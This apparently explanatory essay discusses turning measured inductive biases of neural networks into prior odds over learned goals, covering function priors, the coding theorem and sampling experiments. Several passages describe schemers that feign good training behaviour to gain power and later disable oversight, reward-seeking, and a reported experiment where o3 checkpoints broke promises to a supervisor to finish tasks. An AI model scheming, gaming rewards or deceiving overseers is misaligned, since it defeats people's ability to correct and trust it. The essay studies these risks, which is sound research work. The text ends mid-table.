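# Turning the measured inductive biases of neural networks into prior probabilities over learned goals

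## Priors over learned goals and the steps needed to compute one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network does well on a set of examples. Usually many settings of the parameters would do equally well on the examples but behave differently on other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one of these settings over the rest. Experiments on small networks have measured part of this bias, mainly a tendency towards functions with short descriptions.

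The measurements interest people who work on AI safety because good training performance also leaves a system's goal uncertain. An advanced AI system might perform well in training because it pursues the goal its developers intended, or because it pursues another goal that happened to earn the same score. Some researchers hope to use the measured bias to assign prior probabilities to these goals, meaning estimates of how likely each goal is before anyone looks inside the trained system.

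### Parameters, functions and inductive bias

Random initialisation sets the network's parameters before training starts, typically by drawing them from a bell-shaped distribution. Gradient training then repeatedly runs examples through the network, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples for each move. For theoretical purposes, it helps to ignore the finished network's parameters and consider only the function it computes, which is its rule for turning inputs into outputs. Many parameter settings compute the same function, and the parameter-function map assigns each setting to its function.

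Training data can leave the learned goal undetermined. Suppose a robot arm sorts tomatoes and receives three facts about each one: whether it is soft or firm, red or green, and large or small. There are then eight possible kinds of tomato. The developers want the arm to crate the ripe tomatoes, which for these varieties are the soft ones. But the training set contains only soft red tomatoes and firm green ones, in both sizes. The arm learns to sort these without error, crating the soft red ones and leaving the firm green ones.

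The training data included no soft green or firm red tomatoes, large or small. A function can either crate or not crate each of these four kinds, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the data perfectly. One crates every soft tomato, as the developers intended. Another crates every red tomato, a third crates only tomatoes that are both soft and red, and a fourth crates any tomato that is soft or red. The other twelve depend on size. Adding a million more soft red tomatoes to the training data would not eliminate any of the 16 functions.

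In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven binary variables, showing each network 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions match the target on those 64 inputs and differ from one another on the rest. A learner that picked among these functions at random did no better than chance on the unseen inputs. The networks did much better when the target function was simple, so they must favour some of the fitting functions heavily over others.

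To put a number on that favouritism, Mingard and colleagues use the function prior, P(f): the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. In symbols,

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

where θ stands for a full setting of the parameters, p(θ) is the initial distribution, and the bracket equals 1 when the network with those parameters computes f and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the initial probability of every setting that computes f. A function with a large P(f) occupies a large share of parameter space.

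Bayes' rule then gives the probability of f once the network fits a training set S:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

The term P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 if it gets any wrong, and P(S) is the same for all functions. So the functions that fit keep the same relative probabilities they had before training. Suppose 4% of randomly initialised arms would sort by redness and 1% by softness. If someone drew random arms and kept only those that fit the tomato data, the redness sorters would still outnumber the softness sorters four to one. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient training picks functions in the same proportions as random drawing.

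### Four classes of goal

Goals add a difficulty because two systems can do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose the arm's controller is now a capable general-purpose model that makes plans and knows it is in training. In *Scheming AIs*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2023) sorts the systems such training might produce into four classes.

| Class | Carlsmith's term | What it pursues | Why it crates soft red tomatoes |
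|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-goal system | Training saint | The thing the reward process rewards | It wants ripe tomatoes in the crate |
| Misgeneralised system | Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Another goal that coincided with the intended one in training | It wants red things in the crate |
| Reward-seeker | Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward in training, for its own sake | The scoring camera gives points for it |
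| Schemer | Schemer | Power later, for itself or other AIs | A good score keeps it in service until it can act on some other goal |

Carlsmith defines the first class by the goal the reward specifies, which may differ from what the developers had in mind. If the camera awards points for red tomatoes, a perfect training saint has red tomatoes as its goal. The label "intended-goal system" is therefore accurate only if the reward matches what the developers intended.

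The schemer needs the most machinery. On Carlsmith's account, it must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It must also care about consequences beyond the episode, the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the model to optimise, and judge that a high score now will give it or other AIs more power to serve those later ends. A misgeneralised system needs none of this. An arm that pursues red things has the wrong goal, but it doesn't plan to hide that goal and will fail openly on the first firm red tomato.

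Trained systems do not fill such gaps at random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning agents had roughly consistent preferences among objects that had never been training goals, although the training objective did not require consistency. Shape tended to affect these preferences more than colour did. A prior over goals would have to predict such regularities.

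Testing a system on a soft green tomato can distinguish the intended goal from the love of red, but not from reward-seeking, since the intended-goal system and the reward-seeker will both crate the tomato as long as the camera scores correctly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish these two in a real model. They took saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores outputs) rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. A late version of the model broke the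 promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

So the distinction has observable consequences, at least once the model's beliefs about the grader and the developers diverge. The method does not distinguish schemers from other reward-seekers, however. Højmark and colleagues count a system as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, because the two look the same under oversight. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, by the pseudonymous forum writer N8 Programs (2026), describes "sparks of scheming" in recent models, pieces of the relevant reasoning that are not yet coherent enough to count as full scheming.

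Carlsmith expects real systems to mix his classes, and other classifications are possible. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, groups reward-seekers with other systems that aim to be selected by training, and adds a class for patchworks of narrow drives. In the essay's simplified model, a reward-seeker, a schemer and a well-tuned patchwork can all reach the maximum score, so which one training produces depends on other factors, which the essay calls the "implicit prior". These may include habits from pretraining, the simplicity of a goal, the number of goals of a given type, and the speed of the reasoning a goal requires. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that the outcome matters because a system that seeks long-run power may behave impeccably in training and then disable oversight once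 deployed.

### Odds and bits

Comparisons between classes are easiest in odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. Write down Bayes' rule for each hypothesis and divide one by the other, and the overall probability of the evidence cancels. A derivation in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasting with AI agents, arrives in this way at

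posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it.

In the arm example, the prior odds are 1 to 4 for softness against redness. Both goals predict the training behaviour equally well, so the training data have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. Now someone offers the arm a soft green tomato, and the arm crates it. If a softness sorter would do this 80% of the time and a redness sorter would do it by mistake 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 16, and the odds become 4 to 1 for softness.

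A bit is one doubling of the odds, so ten bits make odds of 1,024 to 1 and twenty make about a million to 1. Multiplying odds means adding bits. The arm's odds began two bits against softness, the evidence added four bits, and the odds ended two bits in favour. Bits from several pieces of evidence add in the same way if the pieces are independent given the hypothesis. Ten repeats of one test on one tomato are not independent in this way, so they do not supply ten times the bits.

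"Bit" also has a second meaning here. The complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of its shortest description, and these are bits of text, not bits of odds. Carlsmith warns against conflating the two. If "simple" merely means "has a high prior", then simple hypotheses are more likely by definition, which is uninformative. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simpler by some independent measure are more probable. For neural networks, the claim takes the form of a rule that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−aK), though the strict version gives only an upper bound on P(f). The slope a is the number of bits of odds a function loses for each extra bit of description, so it loses one bit when a = 1 and half a bit when a = 0.5.

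Current estimates of the probability of scheming are not based on any such measurement. Carlsmith puts it at about 25%, conditional on developers using standard methods to train a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat above human level. That is odds of 1 to 3, or about 1.6 bits against. He describes this as "just pulling a number from my gut" and says he would like to see people attempt a quantitative model. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) also gives a probability of about 25%, but that is the probability that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete are scheming. A measured prior could change these estimates substantially. For example, ten bits against scheming would mean a probability of about 0.1%.

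The prior matters so much here because ordinary evidence is weak. A competent schemer passes the same tests as a system with the intended goal, as long as it believes they are tests, so each pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds. Training can still shift the odds when the classes earn different scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a flawed reward works against the intended goal, because a system that follows instructions loses points whenever disobedience would score higher. In the other direction, Carlsmith notes that schemers have to put effort into reasoning about power and about when to defect, which may reduce their performance somewhat. A full calculation needs these likelihoods as well as the prior.

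### From a measured bias to a number

Getting from experiments on small networks to odds on goals takes four steps.

1. Measure the function prior: find out how P(f) varies across the functions a network can compute.
2. Show that gradient training draws from this prior, so that it selects among fitting functions roughly as random drawing would.
3. Show that the agreement holds for large pretrained models, where the goals in question would arise.
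4. Sort functions into goals, and add up the probability that falls to each class.

Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁸ random parameter settings for their seven-input problem, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. A function much rarer than one in a hundred million will normally not appear in such a sample, so P(f) has to come from a fitted rule or an indirect estimate for nearly all functions.

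Mingard and colleagues cite direct evidence for the claim about gradient training, a comparison in which the two ways of selecting functions agreed to first order across many datasets and network designs. Goals could still depend on the route training takes. A model that loses reward for a crude form of cheating early in training may never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded, and a prior based on shares of parameter space would not capture this effect.

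Large language models are first pretrained to predict text and then trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a network that already has concepts and habits, rather than from a random initialisation. If pretraining still shapes behaviour at the end of training, as the behavioral selection essay holds it does in current models, the prior that matters for goals may be the pretrained model's.

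Sorting the functions requires someone to decide which ones count as a schemer's, but a function records only behaviour, not motive. Even with that list, knowing how simple each function is would not be enough to determine their total probability. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and in the strongly biased networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, P(f) fell fast enough to roughly cancel this growth, so the total probability was nearly the same at each complexity. A class of many complex functions can therefore have as much probability as a class of a few simple ones. This is partly why people still disagree about whether counting the goals that lead to scheming is meaningful.

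A successful calculation would produce a number with a defensible error range and show how much of the uncertainty each step contributes. For example, it might find that schemers are six bits less probable than reward-seekers, give or take three, which means odds between 1 to 8 and 1 to 512. The range matters as much as the central figure, because an error in an exponent can change the odds by orders of magnitude. If the descriptions of two goals differ by 20 bits, a slope of 1 gives odds of about a million to one between them, while a slope of 0.5 gives about a thousand to one. An error range from twenty bits against scheming to twenty bits in favour would allow near-certainty either way and give Carlsmith no reason to revise his 25%.

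## Why simple functions should take up more parameter space

The rule that a function loses probability with each extra bit of description comes from a theorem Leonid Levin proved in 1974 about randomly written computer programs. The version that covers neural networks is weaker because it caps the probability of complex functions without guaranteeing that any particular simple function is common.

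### Random programs

Suppose someone writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit and runs it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. The programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. A program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l). The Kolmogorov complexity of an output x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, since no program much shorter than the record prints it.

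The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the probability of x by itself, so the total cannot be lower than that. Levin proved the harder half, that all the longer programs printing x add at most a constant factor. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give the result, called the coding theorem, as

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

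where O(1) stands for a number of bits that does not depend on x. Apart from that constant, an output that is ten bits simpler is about a thousand times more likely. The theorem is about strings, but *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that it extends to discrete functions. A yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs can in any case be written as a string, by listing its 128 answers in order.

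No one can apply the theorem directly to a network, for two reasons. First, no general method can compute K, because finding the shortest program would require knowing which programs finish. Second, a network is not a universal computer, because it turns every parameter setting into a function by a fixed procedure that always finishes.

### The bound for networks

Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a weaker result for maps of this more limited kind. For a neural network, the inputs are parameter settings and the outputs are functions.

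1. Run through every input, apply the map, and tally how often each output appears. A short program can do this if it already has the map and the number of inputs.
2. Use the tally to give each output a code word, with short words for common outputs. A standard code gives output x a word of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so an output with probability 1/1,024 gets 11 bits.
3. The tallying program and the code word together describe x, so the shortest description of x cannot be longer than they are. Rearranged, this gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map) + O(1)), where K(x | map) is the complexity of x for someone who already has the map.
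4. Assume that the map itself has a short description. Having it then saves few bits in describing x, and K(x | map) is close to K(x).
5. Replace K with something computable. The usual choice is Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which counts the distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds in a string.

Two constants, a and b, absorb the errors introduced along the way:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The offset b raises or lowers the cap by the same factor for every function. Its default value is zero, which *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* adopts throughout. The slope a follows from how far the cap has to fall. At the highest complexity it comes down to about 1/N, where N is the number of possible outputs, so with b at zero

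a ≈ log₂(N) / K_max

The slope depends on the complexity measure as well as the network. A network that can compute all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven binary inputs would have a slope of 1 if the most complex function scored 128 on the measure, and 0.8 if it scored 160. Dingle and colleagues estimated slopes of 0.32 for the folding of RNA molecules, 0.60 for a model of financial trading and 0.13 for a model of plant growth. An extra 20 bits of complexity lowers the cap by a factor of about 4,000 at a slope of 0.60, but only by a factor of about six at 0.13.

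The derivation requires the map to meet five conditions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) checked whether neural networks meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | Do networks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The map has a short description | Otherwise the details of the map decide which outputs are common | Yes, for large enough inputs: a short procedure fills in the weights and evaluates the network |
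| There are many more inputs than outputs | Otherwise probabilities have little room to vary | Yes, when the network has ample parameters |
| There are many outputs | Very small systems behave erratically | Yes |
| The map is nonlinear | Linear maps show no bias | Yes |
| Few outputs only look random | Compression mistakes strings such as the digits of π for complex ones | Probably: no function with both high probability and high LZ complexity turned up |

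The first condition supports the bound less than it appears to, because it concerns what happens as outputs grow large. The answers of a seven-input function take up 128 bits, the same as 16 characters of text, and any ordinary program that builds and evaluates a network is longer than that. At this size, the unknown constant could be large enough to make the bound uninformative. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that the formula works surprisingly well on small systems and conjecture that it holds well outside the range where they can prove it. The evidence for the bound in small networks is therefore experimental.

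The argument also doesn't show that a network has any bias. A map that produced every output equally often would still satisfy the upper bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues state the result as a conditional: if there is a bias, it will follow the bound.

### Simple functions that are rare

Levin's theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of x because every description of x is also a program that coin flips might produce. Parameter settings are not programs in that sense. A function that is easy to describe in words may still require precisely set weights, or the network may be unable to compute it.

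In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019) compared two folded RNA shapes with the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, and found that one was about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer shape contains several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form, so only specially ordered sequences produce it.

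Specially ordered inputs are scarce, which limits the total probability of outputs far below the cap. By the 2019 argument, outputs at least Δ bits below the cap have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1). For outputs ten or more bits below, that is at most about one random draw in 500. Most draws therefore produce outputs whose probability is near the cap.

That is reassuring about typical draws, but a function chosen beforehand might be one of the rare simple ones. Dividing one cap by another also doesn't give the odds between two chosen functions, since either function's probability could be far below its cap. The rule that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−aK) treats the cap as an estimate, which is an extra assumption for any single function.

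### Fitting the data and counting the functions

Bayes' rule divides the prior probability P(f) of each function that fits the training data by the same number, P(S), so the ratios between these probabilities stay the same and a simpler function keeps any advantage it had. P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit, which is the probability that a random network gets every training example right.

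The total probability at each complexity also depends on how many functions there are. Their number grows roughly as 2^K because there are 2^K bit strings of length K that could serve as shortest descriptions. If the functions lie near the cap, their total probability is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

At a slope of 1, the two factors cancel, so every complexity level has the same total probability. For seven-input functions, complexity would run from about 0 to 128, and each level would hold a little under 1% of the probability, even though about half of all the functions would be at the top level.

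The cancellation holds only at a slope of exactly 1. At 0.9, functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as probable as those of complexity 20, and at 1.1 the reverse is true. The same calculation applies when comparing one function with a class of functions. At slope 1, a single function with a 10-bit description is exactly as probable as about a million functions (2²⁰) with 30-bit descriptions taken together. At 0.5 the class is about a thousand times as probable as the single function, and at 1.5 it is about a thousandth as probable.

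Mingard and colleagues produced a case where the cancellation fails. They drew a network's initial weights from an unusually wide distribution, which weakens the simplicity bias when the network's units use the S-shaped tanh function. They estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random draws nearly always gave one. After training, the network generalised much worse on simple targets than a network with the full bias. So each simple function can be far more probable than each complex one even when most draws give complex functions.

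When the prior is flat across complexities, the training data determine which complexity becomes most probable. A function that errs on a fraction ε of inputs gets m random examples right with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong half the time fits 64 examples with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, while one that is wrong 1% of the time fits them slightly more than half the time. Functions much simpler than the target usually make too many errors to fit the data, and so do nearly all the more complex ones. As examples accumulate, the probability concentrates on functions about as complex as the target. However, the examples can't distinguish between functions that agree on every input training could supply.

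### An exact case: the perceptron

A bias can be proved to exist in one very small network, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a perceptron with n binary inputs, no threshold term and random weights. Let t be the number of the 2ⁿ possible inputs that the perceptron maps to 1. The paper proves that every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n). The proof requires only that the distribution of weights stay the same when any weight changes sign.

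An example with two inputs shows how this works. We first draw the sizes of the two weights, and suppose the first is larger. We then draw their signs, which have four equally likely combinations.

| Signs of the weights | Inputs with a positive sum | t |
|---|---|---|
| + + | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| + − | 10, 11 | 2 |
| − + | 01 | 1 |
| − − | none | 0 |

Each combination gives a different t, so each t has probability 1/4. The values of t are equally likely for any n. Each subset of the weight sizes has a sum, which is zero for the empty subset. For a given choice of signs, t is the number of these sums that exceed the total size of the negative weights. That total is itself one of the sums, and the sums almost surely all differ, so each choice of signs gives a different t.

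Each value of t, the number of input combinations for which a function outputs 1, has the same total probability, 2^(−n). The bias arises because this probability is divided among more functions for some values of t than for others. Only the function that always outputs 0 has t = 0, so it gets the full 2^(−n), while the n functions with t = 1 share the same amount. With seven inputs, the constant function gets 1/128, and each function with t = 1 gets 1/896 on average. Many more functions have t near 64, so each gets far less on average.

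Functions that output few 1s, or few 0s, also have short formulas. Mingard and colleagues proved that a function with n binary inputs and t 1s among its 2ⁿ outputs can be written with fewer than 2n × min(t, 2ⁿ − t) logical connectives. For a seven-input function with a single 1, that limit is 14. Unlike the coding-theorem argument, this derivation does not need to assume a bias.

The two-input perceptron also illustrates the missing lower limit. It can compute only 6 of the 16 possible functions. "Both inputs are 1" has one of the shortest descriptions, but its probability is zero because it would require two weights that are not positive to have a positive sum.

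The theorem concerns the balance of 1s and 0s, which is only a rough guide to simplicity. A function that copies one of its seven inputs has t = 64 but is very simple. In the 2019 study, these copying functions were the most probable of all functions with t = 64 when the perceptron's weights were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, so there is a further bias that the theorem does not cover. This bias was weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution.

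Mingard, Skalse and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks with a standard type of unit, extra layers strengthen the bias towards unbalanced functions. With many layers, almost all the probability goes to "always 0" and "always 1". Any training set that contains both answers rules out both functions, so this part of the bias cannot explain what a trained network learns.

Changing how the inputs are written can remove the perceptron's bias towards unbalanced functions. If each input is written with −1s and +1s instead of 0s and 1s, flipping all of its signs gives another input whose weighted sum has the opposite sign, so exactly half the inputs map to 1. The bias returns as layers are added, but the example shows that a prior over functions can depend on a coding choice unrelated to the task.

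### Whether the result is empty

In a footnote to his report, Carlsmith says he suspects that the general theorem is "fairly vacuous". Given any distribution over parameters, one can construct a code that assigns short words to the probable functions. Those functions are then "simple" only because the code was built that way, which is the uninformative sense he warns against. He finds experiments with LZ complexity more substantive, because they use a practical measure of simplicity.

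The objection is correct about the code-word argument, which works for every map, whatever its outputs look like. The bound is informative only if the map also has a short description, which is the next assumption. Without that assumption, an output's complexity given the map need not approximate any complexity that could be measured without the map.

Dingle and colleagues built a map that lacks this property. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 grid of randomly chosen +1s and −1s, and records whether each result is negative. The map was very strongly biased, with fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounting for more than half of the inputs, but an output's probability had no correlation with its complexity. The grid takes 1,024 bits to write down and an output takes only 32, so the choice of grid determines which outputs are common.

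They then made grids in which each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place, so the first row determines the rest. Simple outputs became more probable only when the first row was very simple. Simple outputs are therefore not always more probable, and a randomly initialised network could have behaved like the random grid. LZ complexity is calculated from the function's list of answers, without reference to the network, so the claim that networks favour functions with low LZ complexity could have turned out false.

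This reply covers networks that start from random weights. A pretrained language model may be closer to the random grid, because the map from later adjustments to behaviour includes its learned weights, which have no short description. The code-word argument would still limit a function's probability by its complexity given those weights. But that complexity could rank functions quite differently from complexity measured without the weights, so a slope measured on untrained networks may not apply to pretrained ones.

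### The choice of description language

Even an independent measure of complexity depends on the language of the descriptions. Suppose one language has a word for "soft" but needs a long definition in terms of wavelengths for "red", while another has a word for "red" but needs a long definition for "soft". Sorting tomatoes by softness is then simpler than sorting them by redness in the first language, but not in the second. The standard answer is the invariance theorem, which shows that complexities in two universal languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them.

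Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the translation constant becomes negligible as strings get longer if the two languages stay fixed, but that for any one string, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference as large as one likes. A constant of 20 bits would be trivial for a string of a million bits, but in a comparison between two functions at slope 1, a 20-bit disagreement changes the odds by a factor of about a million.

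In practice, several reasonable complexity measures have given similar results. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also falls as its shortest logical formula gets longer, and as its output becomes more sensitive to changes in the input, which they measured in two ways. However, the constants a and b differ between measures, and LZ complexity depends on the order in which the inputs are listed.

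The architecture and the initial parameter distribution completely determine P(f), so it doesn't depend on a description language. A description language is needed only when someone uses complexity to predict P(f) for functions too rare to sample. Estimating parameter volume directly would avoid this dependence.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose measuring descriptions relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to. For a reader who knows the play, "Text of Hamlet" completely describes a very long string. On this view, a pretrained model's vantage point would include what it learned in pretraining, so a concept it already has could have a short description even if defining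 it from scratch would take a long one. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but calculating a prior would require a way to measure description length relative to the model's vantage point.

### Whether the bias justifies anything

The resemblance to the coding theorem has encouraged comparisons with Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones exponentially more weight. Mingard and colleagues note a qualitative similarity between this method and learning with simplicity-biased networks. Sterkenburg finds the measured bias interesting but doubts that treating it as a proxy for a single universal preference for simplicity is useful, or even very meaningful. With a suitable choice of universal machine, any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction.

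He also explains why no computable method can be universal. For any computable rule that assigns a probability to the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always adding a bit to which the rule gives a probability of 50% or less. A computer can generate this sequence by running the rule, but the rule never learns to predict it. Every real learner therefore does better on some patterns by doing worse on others, and a network's bias is one example of this limit.

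Classical learning theory has theorems about simple classes of functions. If a class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a member that fits the training data will probably do about as well on new data. Recent explanations of why neural networks generalise appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to good generalisation, and that using the word "simplicity" for both hides the gap.

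A result that Valle Pérez and colleagues use comes close to filling the gap, but simplicity plays no part in it. Suppose the examples are independent draws from one source, and a learner picks among the fitting functions in proportion to the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, its expected error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

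With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and P(S) = 2^(−100), the error is at most about 8%. If P(S) is 2^(−1000), as it would be under a prior with no preference between labellings, the limit is about 51%, which is no better than guessing. The bound therefore depends on how much probability the prior gave to the observed labels. A bias towards simple functions helps when the labels come from a simple rule, but other kinds of rule would require a different bias. This supports the philosophers' diagnosis that generalisation depends on the assumption that the network's biases match its data.

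To forecast which goal a system will learn, we need the bias to exist and be measurable, but it need not be rational. The argument from matching still weakens one reason to expect simple goals. Carlsmith observes that training may favour simple functions because patterns in the world tend to be simple. He adds that this explanation applies less readily to goals because, setting aside some forms of moral realism, there is no true goal for a system to discover.

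## Experiments that sample networks at random

An upper bound on P(f) does not show whether a real network favours simple functions, or how strongly. The direct way to find out is to draw the network's parameters at random many times, without training, and count how often each function appears. This works only if some functions appear repeatedly, so the most direct experiments use yes-or-no functions of a few binary inputs.

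### Counting functions of seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single yes-or-no output. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They checked that the network could compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions, then drew between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ parameter settings from several bell-shaped and uniform distributions.

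With no bias, ten billion draws would almost certainly give ten billion different functions. Instead, some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by how often they appeared, the function at rank r had a probability of about

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r)

This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in ordinary text. Here it has no adjustable constants, and it gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the hundredth most common about 0.01%. The choice of parameter distribution made very little difference to the curve.

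A slope of 1 would produce this pattern. About 2^K functions have complexity K or less, so if simpler functions are more probable, a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K and a probability proportional to 2^(−K). In a second plot, from 10⁸ samples, every function with a high probability had a low LZ complexity, which supported the premise that simpler functions are more probable.

By the same formula, ten billion draws reach only about rank 10⁸ out of 3 × 10³⁸ functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude, but their estimate assumes that the law holds for about 30 orders of magnitude beyond the data.

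They also tested a larger, four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to give 1,000 photographs yes-or-no labels, too many to estimate the probability of each by counting how often it appeared. They instead approximated these probabilities with a Gaussian process, which treats the network as infinitely wide. Across 250 random networks, the more probable labellings were also simpler, in the sense that fewer photographs lay close to an image that the network would label differently.

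The approximation is good enough to show a trend but too coarse for calculating odds. On sets of 1,000 inputs, two ways of computing it gave log probabilities that differed by up to about 10%. For a labelling with a probability of 2^(−300), a 10% difference in the log probability is 30 bits, which changes the probability by a factor of about a billion.

### A network with an adjustable bias

These counts could not show that the bias is why networks generalise well, because the bias of a ReLU network barely changes with the weight distribution. Mingard, Rees and colleagues solved this problem by using tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and +1, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), the journal version of their 2023 study.

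When the weights of a tanh network are small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When the weights are large, the network enters the chaotic regime, where most units sit near one of their two limits and a small difference between two inputs grows with each layer until the outputs are unrelated. In the 2023 version, Mingard and colleagues proved that the bias disappears in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight size, where every function is equally probable. A ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights mostly rescale the output.

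The networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The researchers varied the weight spread, meaning the standard deviation of the initial weights, from 1 to 8, and drew 10⁸ parameter settings. The table compares spreads 1 and 8. Its figure for the probability of the simplest functions at spread 1 comes from Zipf's law, which those networks follow closely.

| | Weight spread 1 | Weight spread 8 |
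|---|---|---|
| Repeats in 10⁸ draws | Many functions recur | No function came up twice |
| Total probability at each complexity | Nearly equal | Rises steeply towards complex functions |
| Probability of one of the simplest functions | About 1% | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| The same, relative to the average function | About 4 × 10³⁶ times | About 10²⁵ times |
| Most common result of training on 64 of the 128 inputs | Simpler than the target | More complex than the target |

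Mingard and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 10²⁵, because no function appeared twice in the sample. They extended the sample's distribution of complexities down to the simplest functions along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, then divided by an estimate of how many functions there are at each complexity. They call this approximation crude, but two smaller systems support it. With four inputs there are only 65,536 functions, so 10⁸ draws give an average of about 1,500 per function, and the contrast between the two spreads was the same. With five inputs, the sample was large enough to include the constant functions even at spread 8, and the probability rose exponentially with complexity, as the extrapolation assumes.

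To test how weight spread affects training, the researchers trained 1,000 networks on each of several target functions. The spread-1 networks' advantage on simple targets shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. In one comparison with 100 training examples, the functions learned at spread 1 had LZ complexities of about 70 or less, while those learned at spread 8 had complexities of about 70 or more. Error also rose with weight spread when similar networks learned to classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Weight spread changes both the prior and the starting point of gradient training, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the prior.

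### Why a factor of 10²⁵ was not enough

A factor of 10²⁵ is about 83 doublings, but the number of functions at each complexity doubles about 128 times between the simplest and the most complex functions of seven inputs. The complex functions as a group are therefore still more probable than a particular one of the simplest functions by about 45 doublings, and a random draw gives that simple function only once in about 3 × 10¹³ tries. If the probability falls at a steady rate over those 128 bits, the slope is 83/128, or about 0.65, compared with about 1 at spread 1.

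Training eliminates most of the complex functions, but too many remain. Suppose the training data fix 64 of the 128 answers, and consider functions that match a simple target on those 64 but differ from it on ten of the others. There are about 1.5 × 10¹¹ of them. Each can be described by giving the target and then listing the ten exceptions, which takes about 48 extra bits. The total probability of these flawed functions, compared with that of the target, depends on the slope:

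| Slope | Flawed functions together, relative to the target |
|---|---|
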